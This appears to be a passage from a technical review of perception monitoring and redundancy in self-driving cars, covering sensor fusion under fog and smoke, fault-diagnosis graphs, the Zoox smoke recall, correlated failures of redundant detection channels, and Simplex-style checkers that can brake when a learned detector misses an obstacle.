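With the same error rates as before, a report from a sensor multiplies the odds that an object is present by 990, and the lack of one multiplies them by about 0.01. Suppose one place in a thousand contains an object, and the radar reports one there but the lidar does not. The two factors multiply to about 9.9, so the probability that an object is there is about 1%.

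Suppose that fog makes the lidar miss 60% of objects at that distance. The lack of a lidar detection then multiplies the odds by only 0.6, and the probability rises to 37%. In the earlier braking example, light braking starts at 0.1% and hard braking at 4.8%. With the same two sensor outputs, the car would therefore brake lightly in clear air and hard in fog.

Lidar detections should also carry less weight in fog. If droplets raise the lidar's false alarm rate to 10% while it still detects 40% of objects, a detection multiplies the odds that an object is present by 4 instead of 990.

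This method depends on detecting fog, which Taylor and colleagues could not do reliably from camera images. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* describes a system that measures how well radar and lidar points overlap. When the overlap shows that the lidar has degraded, the system estimates its own motion from radar points. Comparing whole scenes is more reliable than judging the lidar by a single disputed object. However, the test imitated smoke by deleting lidar scans, which is easier to detect than real smoke because real smoke also adds false points.

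A network can learn how much weight to give each sensor. *SARFusion* estimates how reliable each sensor is in the current scene, combines this with local evidence, and selects camera, lidar or fused features for each candidate object. But learned reliability estimates can also be wrong in unfamiliar scenes, so they need to be checked as carefully as the detections.

### Evidence theory and strong conflict

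A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is no evidence. Evidence theory, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, separates the two cases by allowing part of a source's belief to be assigned to "unknown", as in the roadside system of Geissler and colleagues. When a lidar is in fog, most of its belief can then be assigned to "unknown" rather than to "no object".

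Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their beliefs. Some of the products pair contradictory claims, such as "object" from one source and "no object" from the other. The sum of these products is the conflict K. The rule discards them and divides the remaining products by 1 − K so that they sum to 1.

Suppose the camera assigns 0.9 to "object" and 0.1 to "unknown", while the radar assigns 0.6 to "no object" and 0.4 to "unknown". The conflict is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The belief in an object becomes 0.9 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.54), or 0.78, which is reasonable because the radar was less certain.

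The rule can fail when two confident sources contradict each other. In an example adapted from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, the camera module assigns 99% to "pedestrian" and 1% to "cyclist", and the lidar module assigns 99% to "post" and 1% to "cyclist". "Cyclist" is the only class that both modules assign anything to, so K is 0.9999 and the rule assigns 100% to "cyclist". Multiplying ordinary probabilities gives the same result, because neither module assigned anything to "unknown".

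The remedy is to reduce each source's belief before combining them. If the system moves 10% of each module's belief to "unknown", the result is 47% pedestrian, 47% post, 1% cyclist and 5% unknown. The planner then receives a result that reflects the serious disagreement about the class. Learned modules often output scores close to 1, so designers should apply this reduction by default. The system should also keep the value of K as a warning, because it is the clearest sign that one of the sources is wrong.

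### Finding the faulty module with a diagnostic graph

In a large perception system, one wrong output can make several comparisons between outputs fail. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) gives a method for identifying the module responsible.

An engineer first lists how each module and each output can fail. For Apollo's obstacle detection, Antonante and colleagues considered the camera, lidar and radar detectors and the module that fuses their lists of objects. Each of these four modules outputs a list that can fail in three ways: an object is missing or false, is misplaced by more than 2.5 metres, or has the wrong class. Each module also has one failure mode of its own, for a total of 16.

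The next step is to define three tests for each pair of output lists. The first fails if the two lists contain different numbers of objects in the area that both sensors cover. The second matches the nearest objects in the two lists and fails if any matched objects are at least 2.5 metres apart. The third fails if any matched objects have different classes. Four lists form six pairs, so there are 18 tests.

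The diagnostic graph connects each test to the failure modes that could make it fail. If the lidar's and radar's lists agree with each other but not with the camera's, a single fault in the camera output explains all three results. The lidar and radar could instead share an error, but that explanation needs two faults. The simplest inference method selects the smallest set of faults that explains the failed tests, so it would identify the camera as faulty. The same method would have given the wrong answer in the incident near Pamplona, where two frozen vanes agreed and the working one differed.

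A more flexible method allows for unreliable tests. It assigns each test a probability d of detecting a fault and a probability a of a false alarm. The probability that a test on two outputs passes is the product of one factor for each output, which is 1 − d if the output is faulty and 1 − a if it is correct. A program combines these probabilities with how often each fault occurs and looks for the most likely set of faults. Antonante and colleagues do this with a factor graph, a standard structure for calculating with many connected probabilities.

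In the camera example, suppose d is 90%, a is 5%, and each output has a 5% probability of a fault. The calculated probability is then 80% that only the camera output is faulty, and 18% that no output is faulty and both failed tests are false alarms. The calculated probability that lidar and radar share an error is less than 0.1%, but only because the calculation treats their faults as independent.

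#### How many faults the tests can identify

The number of faults that a system can identify with certainty has a limit. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, took this limit from older work on computers that test each other. To identify any t faulty units among n, a system needs

n ≥ 2t + 1

and at least t other units must test each one. There is also a condition on how the tests connect the units. Three sensors can therefore identify one faulty sensor at most, and two faulty sensors require at least five.

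Identifying faulty units depends on which units test each other as well as how many there are. If each of five computers tests only the next one in a ring, the results can identify one faulty computer. If two are faulty, different pairs can produce the same results, so the tests may not show which two. Five computers would be enough to identify both if each tested more of the others.

For the Apollo graph, the limit depends on how reliable the tests are.

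| Assumption about a test | Failure modes that the system can always identify |
|---|---|
| It fails whenever any of its outputs is faulty | Up to 5 |
| It may pass when all of its outputs are faulty | Up to 3 |
| It may pass whenever any of its outputs is faulty | 0 |

The second assumption allows two detectors to miss the same pedestrian. Antonante and colleagues used the third in their experiments with the simplest inference method, because tests based on it are the easiest to build, so this kind of guarantee does not cover their results. The limit also applies to the number of failure modes rather than the number of sensors. If the camera misses one object and misplaces another, three failure modes are already active, including the one for the camera module.

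For unreliable tests, Antonante and colleagues also derive a statistical limit on the average number of mistakes per diagnosis. With 16 failure modes and 1,650 labelled samples, the true average is, with 95% confidence, at most about 0.5 higher than the average in the samples. This holds only if future scenes come from the same distribution as the samples, so the limit does not apply under distribution shift.

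#### The experiments on Apollo

Antonante and colleagues ran version 7 of Apollo in a driving simulator, on a car with a lidar, a front radar and a front camera for obstacle detection. They built ten difficult scenarios, including an overturned truck and a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle, and varied the weather and time of day. The monitor ran its tests every 0.3 seconds. The table shows how often each method correctly identified whether a failure mode was active, in 165 samples not used for training.

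| Method | All failure modes | Outputs | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 96.7% | 83.0% |
| Best graph neural network | 92.8% | 96.5% | 82.0% |
| Fixed order of reliability | 92.4% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| Blame every output in a failed test | 84.9% | 89.1% | 72.1% |

The factor graph performed best overall, but it beat a very simple rule by only 0.9 percentage points. That rule ranks the radar first, then the fused list, the lidar and the camera, and treats the lower-ranked output as faulty whenever a test fails. This fixed ranking can work well when the camera and lidar make most of the errors, but it would work poorly for a wooden obstacle, which the radar may miss.

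These percentages also make the methods look better than they are, because most failure modes are inactive most of the time. Of the faults that the factor graph reported, 85% were real, but it found only 67% of those that occurred. Raising an alarm after any failed test correctly identified whether anything was wrong in 89% of samples. The factor graph, which sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm, did so in 77%. A sensible design would use the alarm rule to decide when the car should be cautious and the factor graph to decide which source to leave out. The factor graph takes about 0.8 milliseconds, so there is time for both.

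In another simulation, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected it, but the camera and lidar detectors did not. The monitor first raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, when the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. The monitor had no control over the brakes, so the car hit the deer. In ten runs with different light and weather, the alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision, and there were no false alarms.

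The alarm stopped briefly as the car approached, because the deer had left the radar's field of view. The camera and lidar lists then both showed nothing on the road, so the tests passed. Antonante and colleagues suggest that the test could keep track of the deer, since an object that leaves a sensor's view has probably not disappeared. Agreement between sensors is therefore reassuring only when at least one of them can detect the object.

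### A comparison of two object lists

Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) propose a simpler monitor for a car with a camera and a lidar in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*. The monitor calculates a zone around the car from its speed, steering angle and other values, and ignores objects outside it. It then compares the camera's object list with the lidar's, checking each object's class, distance, width and height. If any object lacks a match within set thresholds, the monitor reports an inconsistency, which should make the car switch to a more limited way of driving.

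The monitor's test used a stationary one-eighth-scale model car on a laboratory track. In one scene, only the lidar could detect a wooden dummy outside the zone, and the monitor correctly ignored it. When the dummy was inside the zone, the monitor reported an inconsistency. In the last scene, both sensors detected a traffic light, and the monitor reported that their lists were consistent. The test shows that the software follows its rules, but three static scenes can't show how often it would miss an error or raise a false alarm in traffic.

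The two lists were also less independent than they appear. Both detectors used the same small network design, and the distances in both lists came from the lidar's points, so a wrong lidar distance could appear in both. The monitor also treats two empty lists as consistent, so it would give no warning if both detectors missed the same pedestrian.

Requiring a match for every object causes many alarms in a busy scene. If two independent detectors each miss 1% of objects, they disagree about 2% of them. With ten objects in the monitored zone, at least one lacks a match in 18% of comparisons. At ten comparisons a second, the monitor would raise almost two alarms every second. Restricting the zone to the car's path would reduce the number of alarms, as would waiting for a mismatch to persist before raising one.

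### The Zoox smoke recall

On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi operated by Amazon's Zoox drove into heavy smoke from a fire. According to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the smoke hid an active emergency scene that had no cones around it. The car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It reversed with guidance from a remote operator, and first responders then closed two of the three lanes with cones. Nobody was injured. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the incident in Las Vegas.

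Zoox recalled the software in all 105 vehicles that used it on public roads and released an update on 15 July. It said this was the only such event in its fleet. The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the head of NHTSA had already written to robotaxi companies about multiple similar cases, in which their vehicles drove into active emergency scenes.

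The filing leaves the cause field blank and includes no sensor output, so readers can't tell whether the sensors disagreed or whether the software resolved a disagreement badly. The hard braking shows that the system eventually responded to something, but not whether that was the smoke, an object behind the smoke or the loss of visibility.

NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026) describes a defect in which the software could fail to detect the smoke itself, letting the car enter an area of low visibility. Most of the methods above compare objects, and smoke is not an object in the usual sense. It has no clear edges, a car can drive through it, and the main danger is that it hides other things.

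Filters can make this problem worse. *Efficient Real-time Smoke Filtration with 3D LiDAR for Search and Rescue* (2023) describes filters that remove lidar points with few neighbours, because smoke usually produces sparser points than a solid surface does. This helps a robot find the walls of a smoky building. On a road, however, the filtered data may contain no points where the smoke was, and a planner could treat that gap as free space. A filter should therefore mark the area as unknown when it removes the points.

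A car that cannot detect what is behind the smoke can still drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can detect. With a delay of half a second and braking at 3 metres per second squared, it can stop within 30 metres from 43 km/h, and within 10 metres from 23 km/h. It can estimate its detection distance from the farthest point at which the lidar still receives reflections from the road surface. That distance shrinks in smoke even when the camera and lidar object lists are both empty and so agree.

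## Why redundant learned channels fail together

When smoke hides a road from both a camera and a lidar, their object lists agree because the smoke has disabled both sensors. Shared causes like this make redundancy far less valuable than it would be if the channels failed independently. If two channels each fail once in 10,000 hours of driving and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million.

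### The argument for multiplying failure rates

In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020), who worked at Intel, argues for two separate perception channels. He sets a goal of 10 million hours between sensing failures that could cause a crash. To show that one combined system meets it, a company would have to drive 10 million hours without an incident, which he considers infeasible. With 100 cars, it could show in a few months that a single channel reaches 10,000 hours. Two such channels then give 100 million hours, ten times the goal.

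This calculation counts any two failures in the same hour as simultaneous, although most perception errors last much less than an hour. If each failure lasted one second, two independent channels would be wrong at the same moment only about once in 180 billion hours. The timing assumption is therefore conservative, and the calculation's weak point is the assumption that the channels fail independently.

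Mobileye bases its automated driving systems on the same argument and calls the design True Redundancy. One channel uses only cameras, and the other uses only radar and lidar. Each channel has to build a complete picture of the surroundings. Mobileye also uses different methods within each channel. For example, the camera software detects vehicles both by their appearance in one image and by triangulation between several cameras.

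In Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, chief executive Amnon Shashua estimates that human drivers in the United States have an accident with injuries about once every 50,000 hours. A fleet of 100,000 robotaxis, each driving five hours a day, would cover 500,000 hours a day. It would have one such accident a day if the robotaxis were ten times better than human drivers, and one about every 100 days if they were 1,000 times better. Shashua therefore wants 50 million hours between failures.

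If two channels fail independently, each needs only about 7,100 hours between failures for the pair to reach 50 million, because 7,100 is roughly the square root of 50 million. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* therefore estimates that testing a channel takes tens of thousands of hours of driving data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that fuses its sensors early. Shashua compares the two channels to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket, which are unlikely to crash at the same time.

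In its annual report for 2025, Mobileye describes True Redundancy as part of a larger design, Compound AI, which also combines several methods within the camera software and compares live perception with a map. The company claims a "quadratic improvement in precision" because the system fails only if two subsystems fail at once. An error probability of p for one subsystem would then become about p² for the whole system. Mobileye also says its new radar has "almost fully independent failure modes" from the cameras.

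Some advantages of this design don't depend on the multiplication. For example, if mud covers the cameras, the radar and lidar can still guide the car. But a claim of 50 million hours requires more independence between the two channels than their physical differences alone guarantee.

### How a small correlation changes the result

Let p be the probability that a channel fails and ρ the correlation between the failures of two equally reliable channels. A correlation of 0 means that one channel's failure gives no information about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always fail together. The definition of correlation for yes-or-no events gives

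P(both fail) = p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the probability that both channels fail is 0.0001 + 0.00099, or about 0.0011, which is about 11 times the probability for independent channels. If one channel fails, the probability that the other also fails is 10.9% instead of 1%.

The same correlation does more damage when the channels are better:

| Failure probability of each channel | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, correlation 0.1 | Ratio |
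|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 917 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9,900 | 101 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 99,900 | 1,001 |

The last row corresponds to Weast's channels. With a correlation of 0.1, both would fail in the same hour about once every 100,000 hours instead of once every 100 million. Even a correlation of 0.001 would reduce the interval to about 9 million hours, just short of his goal. "Almost fully independent" could describe either correlation, so the phrase is too vague for this calculation.

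Engineers can allow for some dependence in a safety argument by assuming that joint failures are at most c times as common as they would be if the channels were independent. But they can't measure c on frequent errors and then apply it to rare ones. In the table, c rises from 11 to 1,001 for the same correlation as the channels' error rates fall.

A second channel is still worth having. If each channel fails with probability 0.01 and their failures have a correlation ρ of 0.1, the second channel covers 89% of the first's failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a study of programs written by language models, measures the share of the improvement expected from independence that a redundant system achieves. For two equally reliable channels, either of which can detect an object, this share is exactly 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.1 therefore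 gives a reassuring score of 90%, even though the channels fail together about 11 times as often as they would if they were independent.

### Why separate development does not make failures independent

Engineers originally used redundancy to guard against hardware wearing out. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that physical wear can cause independent failures, but that independence cannot be assumed for design faults. Two adjacent bearings break at largely unrelated times. But a design fault causes a failure when a particular input arrives, and redundant channels receive inputs from the same scene.

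Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this observation into a model. Suppose many teams could each develop a channel for the same task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the probability that a channel from a randomly chosen team fails on it. Eckhardt and Lee call this function the intensity of coincident errors, and later writers usually call it difficulty. The average of θ over all inputs is the failure probability of one channel:

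p = E[θ]

If two teams work separately, the probability that both channels fail on a given input is θ(x)·θ(x). Averaged over all inputs, it is

P(both fail) = E[θ²]

The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise the channels fail together with probability greater than p², even though the teams never communicated. When one channel fails, the scene is more likely to be a hard one, so the other channel is more likely to fail too.

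The size of the effect depends on how concentrated the difficulty is. In every row of the next table, each channel on its own fails in 1% of all scenes.

| Share of scenes that are hard | Chance that a channel fails in a hard scene | Both channels fail | Multiple of p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.001 | 10 |
| 2% | 50% | 0.005 | 50 |
| 1% | 100% | 0.01 | 100 |

In the third row, each channel fails half the time in the same 2% of scenes and never fails in the rest. Both channels then fail in 0.02 × 0.5², or 0.5%, of scenes. In the last row, the second channel adds nothing because every channel fails in the same scenes. This is likely when an object is too unusual for any network trained on the available data to recognise.

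A third channel doesn't necessarily help. In the third row, a two-of-three vote fails in half of the hard scenes, exactly as often as one channel alone. If each channel failed in 80% of the hard scenes, the vote would fail in about 90% of them. Accepting any object that at least one channel reports avoids this problem but produces more false alarms.

Testing and retraining may further concentrate failures in scenes that are hard for every method, because engineers usually correct the errors they see most often first. The 2014 survey *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* describes work on conventional programs in which the benefits of diversity decreased over time.

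#### Channels with different hard scenes

The model of Eckhardt and Lee assumes that all teams find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller generalised it in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, such as θ_A for cameras and θ_B for radar and lidar. The joint failure probability becomes

P(both fail) = p_A·p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same scenes tend to be hard for both methods. If scenes that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two channels fail together less often than independent channels would.

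Suppose the camera channel fails half the time in 2% of scenes, the radar and lidar channel also fails half the time in 2% of scenes, and neither fails in other scenes. If no scene is hard for both, they never fail together, whereas they would fail together in 0.01% of scenes if their failures were independent. But if a tenth of each channel's hard scenes are also hard for the other, joint failures are five times as common as under independence. For joint failures to be no more common than under independence, at most one in 50 of each channel's hard scenes can also be hard for the other.

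This is the best theoretical support for True Redundancy. For example, if the camera misses an object in fog and the lidar reports a false point, the two sensors have not both missed the same object. The argument is weaker when fog also shortens the lidar's range, or when a parked van hides a child from every sensor. Different sensors can also share a weakness in their software. In the simulation by Antonante and colleagues, both the camera and lidar detectors missed the deer.

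The channels can also share other components. Mobileye's planned Chauffeur system, for cars whose drivers may look away from the road, combines the two sensing channels with a map. A map error could affect the final picture whichever sensors are working, as one did in the Cruise collision of October 2023.

### Independently written programs

N-version programming is the software equivalent of redundant channels. Several teams each write a program to the same specification, and a voter accepts the majority answer. Knight and Leveson point out in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that the expected gain in reliability depends on the assumption that programs from independent teams will fail independently.

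*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment on whether independently written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions. According to Ganssle, a writer on embedded software, each version went through one million automated tests, and many failed in the same way on the same input. Knight and Leveson rejected the model of independent failures at the 99% confidence level for this problem.

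The result concerns one program, and supporters of N-version programming criticised it. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* stresses that the experiment examined a hypothesis about one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. The experiment doesn't show that several versions are useless, because a set of programs can fail together far more often than independence predicts and still be more reliable than one program.

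High quality does not prevent shared errors either. The 2014 survey on software diversity describes independently developed program versions that had very few faults but still contained the same error. This matters because multiplying the channels' failure probabilities predicts the greatest benefit from redundancy when the channels are already good.

### Redundant neural networks

N-version machine learning applies the same idea to trained models. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) suggests training networks with different architectures, different subsets of the training data or different random starting values, and then voting on their outputs. It justifies this by claiming that the networks make independent errors, but recent measurements on object detectors contradict that claim.

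In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) tested two kinds of redundancy in the CARLA driving simulator. In one, the same detector, YOLOv8n, processed images from up to five cameras, each placed 30 or 60 centimetres to the side of a central one. In the other, up to five different detectors processed the same central image. Each camera recorded 2,000 images.

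For each image, the researchers listed the real objects and all false detections, then calculated the share of these items that every version got wrong. No voting rule can correct these errors. The table gives the average share.

| Number of versions | Shared errors, one detector with several cameras | Shared errors, several detectors with one camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 9.6% |
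| 3 | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 11.4% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 4.4% |

Adding one detector removed about as many shared errors as adding four cameras. Two cameras 30 centimetres apart capture almost the same image, so the same network tends to make the same error on both.

The benefit of adding detectors also shrank quickly. If their errors were independent, each new detector of similar quality would remove about the same proportion of the remaining errors. The second detector removed half of them, but the fifth removed only about an eighth. Some objects were evidently hard for all five, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts.

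Nagao and Machida then tested every pair from a set of seven detectors. Readers can also calculate from their figures how often one detector in a pair is wrong when the other is, averaged over the two.

| Pair | Shared errors | If one is wrong, the other is too |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 77% |
| YOLOv8n and SSD | 15.3% | 72% |
| YOLOv8n and RetinaNet | 10.0% | 59% |
| RetinaNet and FCOS | 8.7% | 51% |
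| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 7.8% | 45% |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 36% |

Nagao and Machida conclude that detectors with different architectures share fewer errors than members of the YOLO family. Their results generally support this, but the pair that shared the most errors, at 15.8%, was SSD and YOLOv5n, which have different architectures. SSD was the least accurate of the five original detectors, and a less accurate detector is less likely to be right when another one fails. Comparing architectures is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the errors that detectors share.

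The table also provides a limited test of whether detectors share errors because they share a backbone, the part of a network that extracts general features from an image. RetinaNet and FCOS both use a ResNet-50 backbone, yet RetinaNet shared more errors with YOLOv8n than with FCOS. A common backbone design was therefore not the main cause of shared errors in this test. Developers often reuse a backbone that somebody else has trained, but the result provides little evidence about detectors that start from identical trained weights.

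#### Error consistency

When two networks are usually right, they agree most of the time by chance. Error consistency corrects for this. It counts two networks as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong, and compares their agreement with the amount expected from independent errors:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means that the networks' errors overlap only as much as expected by chance, and 1 means that the networks always fail on the same inputs. For two equally reliable channels, κ equals the correlation ρ, so an engineer can use it directly in the formula for joint failures.

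Nagao and Machida's figures give a κ of roughly 0.7 between YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n and roughly 0.2 between FCOS and SSD. Both values may be somewhat too high, because any image without objects or false detections counts as correct for both networks. Even so, the lowest value in the table is far above the correlation of 0.001 that would have been enough to spoil Weast's calculation.

#### What voting recovers

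Shared errors limit what redundancy can achieve, and actual voting rules usually fall well short of that limit. The best single detector in the test, RetinaNet, had a mean average precision of 58.8 out of 100. Four detectors with a majority rule reached 60.9. Adding SSD as a fifth reduced the shared errors but lowered the score to 55.9. SSD supplied some correct answers that the others lacked, but the voting rule could not separate them from SSD's mistakes.

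Adding cameras made the combined result worse under every voting rule. Part of this decline comes from the scoring method, which compared side-camera detections with object positions in the central image. A system that measured objects in three dimensions could correct for the cameras' different positions.

The images were simulated and came from one virtual town, and the detectors were far less accurate than a car would need. The percentages would differ on real roads. Better detectors could have a lower correlation, but Knight and Leveson's work gives no reason to assume so, and better detectors also need a lower correlation to justify multiplying their failure rates.

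### Which differences help most

Channels can differ in their sensors, training data, architecture or random starting values. The evidence comes from separate tests with different measures, so ranking these differences depends partly on judgement.

| Difference | Evidence of benefit | What the channels may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Type of sensor | Radar mapped a smoke-filled corridor in which cameras and lidar failed | Hidden objects, labels, map |
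| Architecture | A second detector halved the shared errors in simulation | The image and gaps in the training data |
| Camera position, 30 cm apart | Shared errors fell by a fifth in simulation | Nearly everything in the image |
| Random starting values | Merging six copies of a detector reduced its accuracy | Training data, architecture and image |

A different type of sensor ranks highest because it can supply information missing from the other channel's input. If smoke hides a pedestrian in a camera image, no change to the network's architecture will let it detect her from that image. The advantage depends on the conditions, however, since a camera and a lidar can both fail in smoke.

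Varying only the random starting values of redundant networks gives the least protection against shared errors, because a different starting value doesn't give a network examples of an object that its training data lacked. The test of six copies by Beemelmanns and colleagues doesn't prove that the copies made the same errors, since the merging step may explain the loss in performance.

These experiments did not vary training data separately, so its effect is hard to compare with that of other factors. Eckhardt and Lee's model suggests that training data matters most for rare objects. If the data contains no overturned lorries, a scene with one may have a difficulty close to 1, meaning that almost every network trained on that data would fail on it, whatever its architecture. A second dataset helps only if it contains the missing objects, and two companies that record ordinary traffic in the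 same cities may lack the same ones.

Shared labels can cause networks that use different sensors to fail together. Many developers record all sensors together and label each object once for the whole recording. If annotators overlook a half-hidden cyclist, both the camera and lidar networks are trained to treat that part of the scene as empty. This problem is realistic, since Kang and colleagues found many missing labels in a public dataset. Using a separate labelling team for each sensor would reduce the risk, although both teams might overlook the same cyclist.

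### What a builder would have to measure

A company that claims a joint failure rate has to run both channels on the same scenes. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two separate development fleets, one with cameras only and one with radar and lidar only. A company can use such fleets to test whether each channel can drive alone and to measure how often each fails. It can't use them to measure how often both would fail in the same place, because the two kinds of car do not meet the same pedestrian at the same moment. Measuring joint failures requires cars that carry all the sensors and record both channels' outputs.

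The builder also has to define a joint failure. Two errors form a joint failure if they affect the same object for long enough to change what the car does. If the camera misses a cyclist on the left while the radar misplaces a lorry on the right, that is not necessarily a joint failure. Two misses of the same cyclist may be one even if they begin a second apart, provided both last until the car can no longer stop.

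The amount of driving follows from a simple statistical rule. If a system has no joint failures in T hours, then with 95% confidence its true rate is at most about

3/T per hour

To support a claim of 10 million hours between joint failures, the cars must therefore drive 30 million hours without one. Shashua's target of 50 million hours would require 150 million, which is the scale of testing that separate channels were supposed to avoid. The company can avoid this testing only by assuming that the channels fail independently, because checking that assumption would take about as much driving.

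Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, also argue, for software in general, that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at extremely low failure rates, and that subjective arguments are too weak to justify it instead. Long service can provide some evidence. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review, cites tentative estimates from aviation records of one failure in 1 million to 100 million hours for aircraft software. But a company may retrain a perception network many times a year, and each new version can have different errors from the version that built up the service record.

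Builders can make the test more efficient by concentrating on conditions in which both channels are likely to fail. They divide driving into categories such as clear weather, fog and partly hidden pedestrians, measure the joint failure rate in each, and weight it by how often the category occurs:

P(both fail) = Σ wᵢ · P(both fail in category i)

If heavy fog makes up 1% of driving and joint failures occur only in fog, 300,000 hours in fog provide as much evidence as 30 million hours of ordinary driving. But the channels may also fail together whenever they encounter some rare category that nobody has identified, such as an unfamiliar vehicle, and the calculation would omit those failures.

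A test needs reference data that does not come from the channels being tested. If annotators label a recording using the same camera images and lidar points, an object invisible in both will also be missing from the labels, and the test will count a joint failure as two correct results. Objects placed at measured positions on a test track avoid this problem, as does an additional sensor that neither channel uses.

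A more modest claim is much easier to support. Suppose one channel has a proven rate of one failure in 10,000 hours, and the company wants to show that the other channel fails in at most 5% of those cases. It needs to observe about 60 failures of the first channel, with the second working every time. This takes about 600,000 hours of driving, or 6,000 hours for each of 100 cars. The combined system would then fail at most about once every 200,000 hours. That is 20 times better than the single channel and four times better than Shashua's figure for human drivers, but the interval is 500 times shorter than the 100 million hours calculated by multiplying the two channels' failure rates.

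Mobileye no longer treats a long time between failures as enough. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) require a system to go at least as long between failures as human drivers do and also to eliminate unreasonable risk. The human benchmark lowers the time between failures that redundancy has to achieve, since Shashua estimates that human drivers reach about 50,000 hours. Two channels with a proven 10,000 hours each would meet it if no more than a fifth of one channel's failures coincided with failures of the other.

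## Independent checkers that can override learned perception

A second perception channel that only has to keep the car from driving into things can be simple enough for engineers to work out in advance what it will detect. A complex learned module proposes what the car should do, and the simple checker accepts or overrides the proposal.

### The Simplex architecture

This division of labour comes from the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001 for control software. Two controllers run in parallel. One performs well but is too complex to verify, while the other is less capable but simple enough to verify. The designer defines a set of safe states and, within it, a smaller recovery region. From any state in the recovery region, the simple controller can take over and keep the system safe. The system switches to the simple controller when it reaches the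 edge of that region.

For example, a car at 20 metres per second that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 29 metres to stop. If the system checks the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second, it has to switch to braking at about 31 metres, because the car covers 2 metres between checks.

*Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The 777 has a complex main controller and a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

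Simplex protects against a bad controller, but it still relies on an accurate distance to the obstacle. Chow and colleagues point out that the software that computes this distance is part of the trusted base, the components that must work for the system to be safe. In a car, this software is usually a learned perception module, so the original architecture leaves perception errors unchecked.

### Perception Simplex

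*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim, Sha and colleagues, 2022) adds a checker for one perception error, the missed obstacle. The group chose this error because it recurred in the investigation reports on fatal crashes that they surveyed.

The checker needs only an obstacle's distance, within a known error, and a line on the road that the car can't cross without hitting the obstacle. It doesn't need the obstacle's class, because a path that avoids all occupied ground avoids every obstacle. Height matters only if the car could pass underneath. The checker can also ignore a stationary object that is completely hidden behind another, since a car that avoids the nearer one avoids both.

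Bansal and colleagues set a limit on overestimates of distance but not underestimates, because only overestimates can cause a collision. In their tests, the limit was 10 centimetres plus 5% of the distance, or 2.1 metres for an obstacle 40 metres away.

The checker detects obstacles with Depth Clustering, a lidar algorithm that uses no machine learning. A rotating lidar has a stack of lasers, each tilted at a slightly different angle, so each direction produces a column of points. The algorithm assumes the lowest point is on the road and calculates the slope from each point to the next. On a flat road, the slope stays close to zero. When the slope changes by more than 10 degrees at a point, the algorithm labels that point and all points above it as an obstacle.

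While the car is driving, the checker goes through these steps:

1. It finds all obstacles in the lidar data.
2. It compares them with the network's object list. If the network's detections cover an obstacle, the checker takes no action on it.
3. For each obstacle that the network has missed, it calculates whether the car and the obstacle could meet before the car can stop. It assumes the highest acceleration of which the obstacle is capable.
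4. If they could meet, it applies the emergency brake. It releases the brake if the network then detects the obstacle.

#### What the proof covers

The gaps between lidar beams widen with distance, so an obstacle has to be taller to be detected farther away. Bansal and colleagues derive a limit of the form

height ≥ a · distance + b

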